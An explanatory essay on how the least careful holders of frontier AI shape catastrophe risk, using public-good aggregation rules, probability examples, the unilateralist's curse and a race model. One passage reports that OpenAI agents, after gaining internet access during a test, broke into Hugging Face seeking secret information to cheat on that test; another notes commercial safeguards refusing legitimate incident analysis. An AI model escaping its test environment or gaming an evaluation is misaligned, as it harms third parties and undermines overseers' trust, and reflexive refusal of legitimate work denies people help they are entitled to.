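# The least careful holders of frontier AI and the risk of catastrophe

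## Who can run a frontier model, and how individual care adds up

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies build the strongest ones, but many others can run these models or models nearly as capable, including rival companies, governments, universities, and hobbyists with enough hardware. They differ widely in how careful they are. An AI catastrophe might begin with the least careful of them, or at a fairly careful company that runs far more AI than anyone else.

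*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which pooled the judgements of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does less tangible harm on a similar scale. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death threshold, since one bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. That may partly explain why the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual. People who worry about careless users of AI are mostly thinking of the deaths.

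### Weights, safeguards and agents

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Training adjusts those strengths over many examples until the network does its task well, and the final values are the model's weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the weights are files that can be copied cheaply, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, change it and pass it on. Any such person or organisation is a *holder* of the model, whether they built, downloaded, copied or stole it.

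Most people who use AI don't hold a model in this sense. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on a company's machines. The company can therefore refuse a request, notice a pattern of abuse, close an account, or fix a fault for every customer at once.

A model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help, come in layers. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. Outside the model, they add filters, which check what goes in and what comes out, and monitors, which watch for misuse over time. A holder can simply not install the filters and monitors. The refusals are in the weights and take some effort to remove, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals by mistake. *Frontier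 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data wore down the safety training.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. It creates files, acts on the web and hands work to other agents. Its operator can confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can affect, but an agent whose job is to act in the outside world needs access beyond the sandbox. Here too, whoever runs the model decides whether to give it that access.

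An incident in July 2026 shows how holding a model differs from being a provider's customer. A swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets, and the company's engineers wanted AI help in reading a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, because real attack commands look the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits them. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. No provider could block this use, and no provider could block an attacker who ran the model the same way.

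### Five kinds of holder

Leading developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the fullest control. They can run a model with every safeguard switched off, retrain it, and use it inside the company (*internal deployment*), often before any customer sees it. Their reputation, the law and the wish to sell a product are the main restraints on them.

Other developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in China and Meta in the United States, have the same powers over models that are usually somewhat weaker. Some of them may have caught up partly by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a warning from US agencies that six China-based firms had distilled American models on a large scale. Distillation doesn't require the original model's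 weights. It gives a firm its own model with some of the same abilities, and the firm decides which safeguards to add.

People who download open weights get a model that is a little out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and Bengio and colleagues estimated the gap at less than a year. This delay, the *capability lag*, is the time between an ability first appearing anywhere and less careful holders obtaining it. Once downloaders have the model, nobody can take it back. The original developer cannot see what they do, trace a misuse to its source or make them install a fix. Their main constraint is hardware. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the danger of misuse at the frontier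 comes mainly from well-resourced actors. It is hard to establish how many such downloaders exist.

Someone who stole the weights of one of the best closed models would not have to wait for open models to catch up. They could use the stolen model as freely as a downloaded one, and they would have no product or reputation to protect. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

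Some of those attackers are states, which can become holders by building, buying, downloading or stealing a model. Buying already happens. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that, through a partnership with OpenAI, its Venado supercomputer was running the o3 model on a classified network for national security research, including work on ageing plutonium. Nothing in the announcement suggests carelessness, but outsiders have little hope of checking how anyone uses a model on a classified network, in the United States or elsewhere.

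### Careful in one way, careless in another

Holders differ widely in their *safety practice*, meaning how they test a model, what safeguards they put on it and how well they secure the weights. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while Bengio and colleagues note that others have made no public security commitment.

Separately, they differ in *caution about release*. A developer can keep a model entirely private, offer it through an app or an API, let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers, or publish the weights, with or without the training data and code. Of these, only publishing the weights is irreversible. Open weights also let outside researchers check a developer's claims and let hospitals, for example, keep patient data on site, so it would be unfair to call every such release careless. For models too weak to be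 dangerous, those benefits may well outweigh the added risk.

The remaining difference between holders is how willing they are to let agents act unattended: how many they run, for how long, with what access and with how much human checking.

These three don't have to go together. A company might guard its weights closely and still give its agents unrestricted access to its own network. A government might never publish anything and skip most safety testing. A university group might, for its research, strip the refusals out of a downloaded model and keep the result on an isolated machine. The "least careful holder" could therefore be different for each of the three.

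### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

Safety from an AI catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. In the usual theory, the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer analyzed other ways contributions can combine, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the main cases with city walls. Here x₁, x₂ and so on stand for the effort each person makes.

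Under the **sum** rule, protection is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. For example, when neighbours thicken a single wall, an hour of labour adds the same protection whoever does it.

Under the **weakest-link** rule, protection equals the smallest individual contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ). Brooks retells Hirshleifer's example of this in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. On a low-lying island called Anarchia, each inhabitant builds the dike along his own shore, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone.

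Under the **best-shot** rule, protection is max(x₁, …, xₙ). In Varian's version, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters. Similarly, when a house on a busy street catches fire, one neighbour has to phone the fire brigade, and a second call adds nothing.

Some invented scores for the care of three holders show how much depends on the rule:

| Care of the three holders | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
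|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 2 | 19 | 2 | 9 |
| 12, 8, 2 (the best improves by 3) | 22 | 2 | 12 |
| 9, 8, 5 (the worst improves by 3) | 22 | 5 | 9 |

The rule also changes how much effort people choose to make. In Varian's model, each person gains v if the system holds and loses c for each unit of effort, and so chooses effort x to maximise P(F)·v − c·x, where F is the combined effort under the rule and P(F) is the probability that the system holds. Extra effort helps less and less, so each person stops when the expected gain from one more unit falls to c, that is, where v·P′(x) = c. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the person with the highest ratio of v to c works up to that point, and the others do nothing because they are already protected. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by going above the lowest effort, so everyone comes down to match it. The group's effort can then be no higher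 than the stopping point of the person with the lowest ratio, who cares least about safety or finds effort most burdensome.

Every open release of a strong model adds holders, which makes this worse. Varian shows that when people value safety equally but differ in how hard they find it to take care, adding more of them makes the system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. This is because a bigger group is more likely to include both someone who finds care very easy and someone who finds it very hard.

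The weakest-link rule also gives some reason for hope. Suppose two people can each pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 only if both do. If either expects the other to contribute, he does best to contribute too, because slacking would earn him nothing. If he expects the other to slack, he does best to slack as well, and if both slack, both end up with zero. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with real people in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found, as theory predicted, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule.

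That reassurance is doubtful for AI because it relies on everyone knowing about the weak link and wanting it to hold. A developer who thinks the danger is imaginary has a v close to zero, and a terrorist wants the dike to break. Varian treats the saboteur as an adversary whose effort y subtracts from the defender's effort x, so safety depends on x − y. If the attacker's costs are lower than the defender's relative to what each stands to gain, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker still keeps attacking.

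Brooks objects instead that an islander can build a dike around his own plot. If two people split a square island equally, each needs two side-lengths of dike to cover his own shore. A third side-length encloses his plot completely, so his safety no longer depends on his neighbour. The weakest-link rule therefore holds strictly only where people cannot wall themselves off. Bengio and colleagues list measures that could similarly limit the damage from someone else's carelessness with AI, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling vaccines and keeping backups offline. But they report little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harms.

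One rule may not cover every part of AI safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, puts shared standards for safety testing under the sum rule, basic safety and monitoring in every country under the weakest link, and technical breakthroughs under the best shot. People disagree about which rule best describes the total risk of catastrophe.

### Three routes to catastrophe

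How individual care adds up depends partly on how the catastrophe comes about. The most familiar case is *deliberate misuse*, in which somebody uses a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid. This takes a person who wants to do harm and a model that will help, which is why it matters so much whether safeguards can be removed.

The *accident or loss of control* route does not require a holder who intends harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents, where harm follows from error or unforeseen failure, from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The two can be grouped in one route because the holder wants neither result. The most extreme case is loss of control itself, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face break-in is a small example of this route, and the holder was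 OpenAI, one of the leading developers. OpenAI says the intruders were its models, which had gained internet access during a test and went looking for secret information that would let them cheat on it. Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that loss of control is a worse risk when weights are released than when they are kept closed. Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, publishes open models and so has an interest in the matter.

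*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* observes that a developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. Through this *competitive pressure*, a careless developer can therefore raise the risk without causing a disaster itself, by making its rivals hurry.

One company cannot remove the risk of an AI catastrophe by being careful. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous ones. How dangerous a holder is depends on both its carelessness and its *exposure*, meaning how many agents it runs, for how many hours, and with what access to outside systems. A reckless holder with one machine and a cautious one with ten thousand agents could pose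 similar risks or very different ones, depending on how a catastrophe would come about. This leaves open whether the chance of a catastrophe depends mainly on the least careful holders, including those nobody has yet observed, or on the holders who run the most AI.

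## When the least careful holder decides the total risk

### Adding up independent risks

Suppose that ten holders each have some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that what happens at one has no bearing on what happens at the others. If holder i causes a catastrophe with probability pᵢ, it gets through the year safely with probability 1 − pᵢ. Independent probabilities multiply, so all n holders get through safely with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

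P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Now suppose nine of the holders are careful, with a risk of 0.1% a year each, and the tenth is careless, with a risk of 5%. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The probability that all ten avoid a catastrophe that year is 0.999⁹ × 0.95, or about 94.1%, which leaves a 5.9% chance of catastrophe. The table shows how the total risk changes if some holders take more care, and what the total risk is over ten years if the yearly risks stay the same.

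| Change | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9% | 45% |
| The nine careful holders halve their risk | 5.4% | 43% |
| The careless holder halves its risk | 3.4% | 29% |
| The careless holder becomes as careful as the rest | 1.0% | 10% |

If the nine careful holders became perfectly safe, the total yearly risk would still be 5%. Halving the careless holder's risk would lower the total more than any amount of extra care by the other nine. This would probably take less effort too, because a holder with a 5% risk is likely to have skipped some obvious precautions. But it may resist adopting them if it skipped them on purpose.

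This is closer to the sum rule than to the weakest-link rule. When the risks are small, their products are tiny, so the total is nearly p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ. Removing one percentage point of risk from any holder therefore lowers the total by about one percentage point. The careless holder dominates the total because its risk is larger than that of the other nine combined. If there were fifty careful holders instead of nine, together they would add about as much risk as the careless holder, though a larger group is also more likely to include someone even less careful.

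### How much each holder runs

A yearly risk of 5% could come from a few very dangerous runs of a model or from many fairly safe ones. If each run has a probability q of causing a catastrophe, and a holder makes n runs in a year, its yearly risk is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is close to n × q when that product is small. Here q reflects the holder's care, and n is the part of its exposure that is easiest to count. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains the equivalent distinction in the economics of accidents between activity level, such as how many miles someone drives, and care level, such as how cautiously they drive each mile.

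Suppose a careless holder makes a million runs a year, each with a 1 in 20 million chance of catastrophe. Its yearly risk is 4.9%. A careful holder is 50 times safer per run, at 1 in a billion, but makes 100 times as many runs, so its yearly risk is 9.5%, about twice as high. Their combined risk is 13.9%. Halving the careless holder's risk per run would lower the total to 11.8%, while halving the careful holder's would lower it to 9.5%.

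A more careful holder is still the larger source of risk if its exposure is greater by a larger factor than its safety per run. A leading developer could easily run 100 times as many agents as a university laboratory, in which case it would add more risk than the laboratory if it were 50 times safer per run, but less if it were 500 times safer. It is much harder to find out how much safer the developer is than how many more agents it runs.

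*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes in a year, and reports how experts thought AI would affect each number. The experts discussed ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with a gang's software. Some doubted that AI would add many new affiliates, because the hardest barrier is getting a gang to accept you, and one gang, LockBit, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without a gang by using old open-source code. The argument for more attempts per attacker was that a good enough AI would let existing affiliates automate much of their work. If that is right, AI could raise the number of attacks a good deal without creating many new attackers.

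Multiplying the number of runs by the risk per run assumes that runs are independent, which is wrong for some failures. If a model has a hidden flaw that will appear in any long period of use, the risk depends mostly on whether the flaw exists, and the hundred-millionth run adds almost nothing. A heavy user also sees more near misses and has more chances to learn from them. But a count of runs leaves out how much access each agent has. An agent that can spend money or change other people's computers may carry more risk in an afternoon than a thousand agents in a sandbox.

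### Failures with a shared cause

A hidden flaw can also link the holders' failures, and then the product formula no longer applies. If ten holders each have a 5% risk of failure and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a single cause makes all ten fail together, the chance is only 5%. If half of each holder's risk comes from a cause common to all of them, the chance is about 25%.

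However correlated the holders' failures are, the total risk is at least the largest single pᵢ and at most the sum of them all. The correlation matters a great deal for ten holders at 5% each, where those limits are 5% and 50%, but hardly at all for the nine careful holders and the careless one, where they are 5% and 5.9%. The weakest-link rule holds exactly at the lower limit, where the total equals the least careful holder's risk. This happens if everything that would defeat a careful holder would also defeat the careless one, because the careful holders then add nothing to the total.

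Real holders have much in common. Everyone who downloads the same open-weight model gets the same flaws, and many organisations get their AI from the same few companies. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* points out that the Australian Public Service increasingly uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, which runs on OpenAI models. A fault in one of those models could reach every customer in the same week. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave infrastructure providers comparatively little responsibility for AI risks, even though these companies supply the computing on which the risks spread.

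A shared cause of failure makes a catastrophe in any given year less likely than independent causes would. But ten holders that each have a 5% annual chance of failing still average one failure every two years, and with a shared cause the failures come ten at a time. Anyone who hopes that rival holders will check one another should want their failures to be independent, because a holder that has failed in the same way can't check the others.

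The formula also counts every serious failure as a catastrophe, although people might contain some of them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what to do when it fails. Mengesha thinks even prevention that works 99% of the time is unlikely to stop every failure. One scenario in the paper is a cyberattack that ends up compromising biosafety procedures in research laboratories, a situation that no single company's rules would cover.

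If this kind of preparation allowed governments and companies to contain half of all serious failures wherever they began, every pᵢ would halve, and the total for the nine careful holders and the careless one would fall from 5.9% to 2.9%. That is a bigger improvement than the careless holder could make by halving its own risk, and it doesn't require persuading that holder of anything. Mengesha expects too little investment in such preparation, however, because everybody benefits but the burden falls on whoever has to slow down, narrow a product's use or pay for people on standby. One proposed remedy is a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. Such a registry might not do much about a failure that spreads in hours.

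### The unilateralist's curse

A group can end up with the same problem even when nobody in it is reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some step without the others' consent. Each judges independently whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, most of them may see that, but one person's misjudgment is enough for the step to be taken. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that somebody will.

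In their model, N agents consider an initiative whose true value to the world is V\*. None of them knows V\*. Each sees it with a random error d, and goes ahead if V\* + d is above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is no larger than x. When V\* is negative, an agent goes ahead by mistake only if the error is larger than −V\*, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*). The chance that at least one agent makes the mistake is then

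P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V\*)ᴺ

This is the product formula again, with the same p for everyone. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the initiative's true value, V\*, is −1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does is about 50% with four agents, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. All the agents are equally careful and have equally good judgement, so the "least careful" one is whoever made the largest error in the optimistic direction.

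Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case similar to publishing model weights. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and printed it, because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The four governments' restraint could not keep the mechanism secret once a fifth party disagreed. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong. They are surer that Thomas Austin, a landowner, was wrong to release a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia for hunting in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

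Trout imagines the AI version as an idealistic startup founder who believes he has worked out how to align superhuman AI with human values, dismisses the few outsiders who can see what he is doing, and releases the AI. Competition selects for such people. Trout compares the race to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Likewise, the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

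Agents can counter the curse by pooling what they know, voting, or following a rule that leaves the decision to one of them. In 1974 many American microbiologists paused work on recombinant DNA until they could meet and agree on guidelines, which they did at Asilomar the following year. Agents who cannot communicate can each demand stronger evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much stronger for a case where good and bad initiatives are equally common and the errors in the agents' estimates are as large as the usual spread of true values. In that case, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

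Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that the leading AI developers enforce restraint much as the American nuclear power industry does. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin the reputation of all of them, so they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The industry's mutual insurer now sells policies only to the institute's members and uses the inspections in setting premiums. A similar scheme could well work for a handful of large AI firms that need insurance, but not for people who run downloaded models at home, because they don't need a policy.

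People disagree about how often the curse does real damage. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that many institutions already deal with the problem. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually send it on to the next stage, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three. Such safeguards can also be temporary. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that a 2023 order made American companies building powerful models share safety details with the government, but that this oversight disappeared with a change in politics.

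*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history is full of people who were right to act alone, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a principle of deferring to the group would mostly slow down progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, though they suspect that people who acted alone are remembered more often when they were right.

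The essay is probably right about most AI decisions, since a company can withdraw a bad product. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is different because nobody can undo it. The essay allows for special caution in sharing weapons technology, but adds that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor there.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. The first is that each agent's errors are independent. Developers read the same research and hire from the same small pool of people, so they are likely to share some errors, which weakens the curse. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken release in the example would stay at 16% however many developers there were. The second assumption is that everyone is aiming at the common good. Developers also have commercial reasons to release, which bias their judgements towards going ahead even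 without random error. The model leaves out this pressure, which makes a bad release more likely.

### Which rule fits which route

Hirshleifer wrote in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that the weakest-link rule tends to arise where each individual has a veto over the total. That is a useful test for each route to catastrophe.

Deliberate misuse comes closest to being a case where the least careful holder decides the total risk. A person who wants a model's help with a biological weapon can try several. If nine developers' models refuse and the tenth's helps, the nine refusals haven't protected anyone from that person. A developer who publishes a sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards can therefore undo much of the protection that other developers' care provides.

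The relevant minimum is the least careful holder whose model is sufficiently capable for the task, because a model that cannot help with a weapon doesn't add to this risk, however carelessly someone runs it. As the capability lag closes, more holders will have such a model. Refusals by other models may still stop attackers who are too lazy or unskilled to look for an alternative, and an attacker may need money, materials or accomplices that no model can supply. The least careful holder therefore does not entirely determine the risk of misuse, especially by attackers of middling ability.

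*Accidents* follow the sum rule, with each holder's care weighted by its exposure. No attacker picks the weakest holder, so a failure can happen wherever people run models, and is most likely where they run many with broad access. A careless holder with a single machine adds little to the total risk. Accidents would come closer to following the weakest-link rule only if the least careful holders also ran their agents on a large scale, or if a single accident anywhere could start something that nobody could stop.

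A *takeover by the first very capable system* follows a different rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2016, in which n competitors race to build transformative AI and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. One of them wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

Before anyone knows who will win, the risk is an average. If holder i has a chance wᵢ of getting there first, and its system would then cause a disaster with probability pᵢ, the total is

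P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In the ten-holder example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% if one of the nine careful holders' systems comes first and 5% if the careless holder's does. If all ten are equally likely to win, the total risk is about 0.6%. It rises to about 2.6% if the careless holder has an even chance of winning, and falls to 0.1% if it has no chance. On this route, a careless holder therefore adds very little risk if it is far behind the frontier but a great deal if it leads, and it may have taken the lead by cutting corners.

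Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, use a related rule in which the danger depends on how far the most capable firm has gone beyond a safety threshold common to all firms, so the leader again determines the risk. Both models assume that only the front-runner matters. If several developers reached the same level within weeks of each other, and any of their systems could take over, the product formula would apply again and the least careful developer would affect the total risk.

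### Weakest link or best shot

Researchers have disagreed over which kind of public good AI safety is. AI Impacts (2016), a group that studies the future of AI, applied a classification by the economist Scott Barrett to a world in which governments build superintelligent AI. It classed solving the technical problems of making such a system safe as "single best effort", Barrett's name for the best-shot rule, because one country could solve them for everybody. Defending the Earth from asteroids is in the same category. AI Impacts thought governments would probably make a substantial attempt at these problems if they were not racing. It worried more that a country might keep the benefits for itself. It classed protection against that as "mutual restraint", which depends on countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons.

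The opposing argument is that one misaligned superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because it could stop every rival project. The country or group that cares least about safety is therefore the most likely to cause a catastrophe for everyone. Blomquist and colleagues give a less dramatic reason for applying the weakest-link rule to basic safety and monitoring. They compare unsafe AI development to an infectious disease, which can start in one place and cross borders.

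The superintelligence argument doesn't quite support the weakest-link rule. A group with no concern for safety can cause a catastrophe this way only if it builds superintelligence first, or at least before anyone has built a defence. The disease comparison supports the rule better because it doesn't depend on who is ahead.

The best-shot view also has a gap, because a safety method reduces risk only where holders use it. Suppose somebody publishes a method that removes 90% of a holder's risk. If only the nine careful holders adopt it, the total falls from 5.9% to 5.1%. If the careless one adopts it too, the total falls to 0.6%. Invention follows the best-shot rule, but most of the benefit in this example depends on the holder least likely to adopt the method. That holder is much more likely to adopt a method that costs nothing, or that makes a model more useful as well as safer, than one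 that makes the model slower or more expensive to run.

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which better tools for understanding a model's inner workings may help people oversee it, but may also help them build a more powerful one. A developer or government that discovers such a tool has a reason to keep it from rivals, and then the best safety tools would not protect everyone. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work is easy to separate from capabilities, including testing procedures, tools for detecting harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. They consider alignment research and methods for overseeing very capable systems much harder to separate. Those are probably the methods that matter most for preventing a takeover.

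The choice of rule affects what governments should do. In Barrett's scheme, a best-shot good may need an agreement about who pays, but enforcement is not normally hard. A weakest-link good needs universal minimum standards, which are usually hard to enforce. Mutual restraint is also hard to enforce, though norms can help, as the taboo on using nuclear weapons has since 1945.

In theory, people who know they depend on the weakest link should want to do their part, but wanting to cooperate may not be enough. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed. Nobody knows how much care is enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, so cooperation on AI could easily collapse too.

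Blomquist and colleagues also see a political danger in treating AI safety as everybody's job, because it could make the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems less accountable. Weakening their accountability for accidents would be a serious mistake, since those companies probably run the most AI. But if only these companies and states were held accountable, attackers could still misuse whichever capable model refuses least.

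## How the least careful competitor changes what the others do

The calculations so far treat each holder's care as fixed. But competing developers may lower their standards because a rival has lowered its own or they expect it to. If this effect is strong, a careless developer raises the total risk by more than its own share, and a careful developer may soon become less careful.

### A contest with a hidden danger threshold

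During the Second World War, physicists in the American and German nuclear programmes worried that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. But a side that held back might lose the war. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this dilemma that also applies to AI.

In the model, N players each develop their own version of the same technology. Player i chooses a number xᵢ between 0 and some maximum, where a higher number means less restraint. For an AI developer, x measures how much the AI may do without human approval. Loosening the restraints takes no resources and makes the technology stronger.

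This scale has a danger threshold, and if any player's x reaches it, a catastrophe hits all the players. Nobody knows where the threshold is, but everyone knows F(x), the probability that a given x reaches it. Because the threshold is the same for everyone, the total risk is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest x that any player chooses. This is the weakest-link rule, with the least restrained player as the weak link.

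If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

Here α measures how decisive a technological lead is. If α is close to zero, everyone has about the same chance of winning, however strong their technology. If α is 4 and there are two players, the player with 10% stronger technology wins 59% of the time. If α is very large, the player with the strongest technology almost always wins.

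A player gets −1 in a catastrophe, 0 for surviving but losing, and πᵢ for winning. (π is only a label here, not the number 3.14.) The expected payoff is therefore

Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] × (probability of winning) × πᵢ − F(x_max)

A player with a π of 0.5 would accept up to a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in exchange for otherwise certain victory. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, at first thought it better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to take any chance of ending mankind, which amounts to a π of zero. He later settled on about three in a million as the highest chance he would accept.

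If a player is more restrained than the least restrained one, its extra restraint makes it less likely to win without making anyone safer, because the risk depends only on x_max. It therefore does best to loosen its restraints until it has caught up. The same is true of every other player, so in any equilibrium (a situation where no player can gain by changing its choice alone) all the players have the same x, however differently they feel about the danger.

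The players could settle at many different levels, but a level is stable only if no player wants to go above it. The most reckless player, the one with the highest π, has the most to gain from going higher. If that player prefers to stay, so do all the others. The most reckless player's preferences alone therefore determine which levels are stable, however much the others fear the risk.

Complete recklessness by everybody is always an equilibrium as well. If all your rivals have dropped every restraint, keeping yours only helps them win.

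### How many rivals, and how reckless

For the players to settle at a level x\* below the maximum, this condition has to hold:

(N − 1)/N² × απ/(1 + π/N) ≤ ε(x\*)

The left side measures the incentive to loosen. N is the number of players, α is the decisiveness of the contest, and π is the value the most reckless player puts on winning. When the players are level, α(N − 1)/N² is how much a small loosening improves one player's chance of winning. The term 1 + π/N is what the most reckless player would lose in a catastrophe, where 1 is the loss from the catastrophe itself and π/N is the winnings that player could otherwise expect.

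The right side, ε, is the *survival elasticity*, the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1%. In Polborn's example, when x rises from 100 to 101, the chance of survival falls from 0.6 to 0.588, or by 2%, so ε is 2. If the temptation is larger than ε, the most reckless player loosens its restraints and the others follow.

The table gives the temptation for some invented values, with α = 4. The last column shows the lowest risk of catastrophe at which the players could settle, assuming the risk rises in proportion to x.

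| Players | π of the most reckless player | Temptation to loosen | Lowest stable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 18% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.60 | 39% |

The condition ensures only that no player can gain from a small step. With ten players, risks of 15% and 38% would satisfy it in the last two rows, but the most reckless player could still gain from one large step at those levels, so the stable risks are slightly higher.

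Surprisingly, Polborn finds that once there are two developers, adding more makes them less reckless, as long as the highest π is no more than 1. A lone developer has nobody to beat and would choose a completely safe level, so the danger is greatest with exactly two. With more developers, a small loosening of safety is less likely to be enough to beat all the others, but dying in a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others die.

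This is only reassuring if the newcomers are no more reckless than the players already there. In the last row of the table, nine players have a π of 0.5 and the tenth has a π of 2. That one player more than doubles the stable risk, making it higher than with two players. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is this reckless.

A low π doesn't help much if the contest is decisive enough. With a π of 0.01, two players would each accept only about a 1% risk in exchange for certain victory. The lowest stable risk for them is about 1%, but if a 1% lead is enough to win 98% of the time, they end up with a risk of about 50%. The belief that the first company to reach some level of AI will win everything is therefore dangerous, even among people who are frightened of the technology.

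In Polborn's model, the players choose simultaneously, but the same payoffs show when a promise of restraint could work. Suppose one of the two players in the first row could bind itself, publicly and permanently, to a level with a risk of only 10%. Its rival would then not need to go so far to win, and would do best at a level with a risk of about 15%. The player that bound itself would win much less often, but it would still be better off than before, because the risk would have nearly halved. A promise it could take back wouldn't have this effect, because the player would be tempted to catch up as soon as its rival had chosen a level. With ten players, one player's promise would change very little, because the other nine would still be competing.

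Some of the model's assumptions make matching the least careful player look more inevitable than it is. Polborn notes that if raising x is expensive, for example because it requires investment, players who care much less about winning may stay well below the others. The model also makes the strong assumption that a single threshold applies to everyone. If each developer's system could fail in its own way, each extra developer would add risk, as in the product formula, and a company that kept its restraints would at least reduce its own part of the total.

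### Races with a single winner

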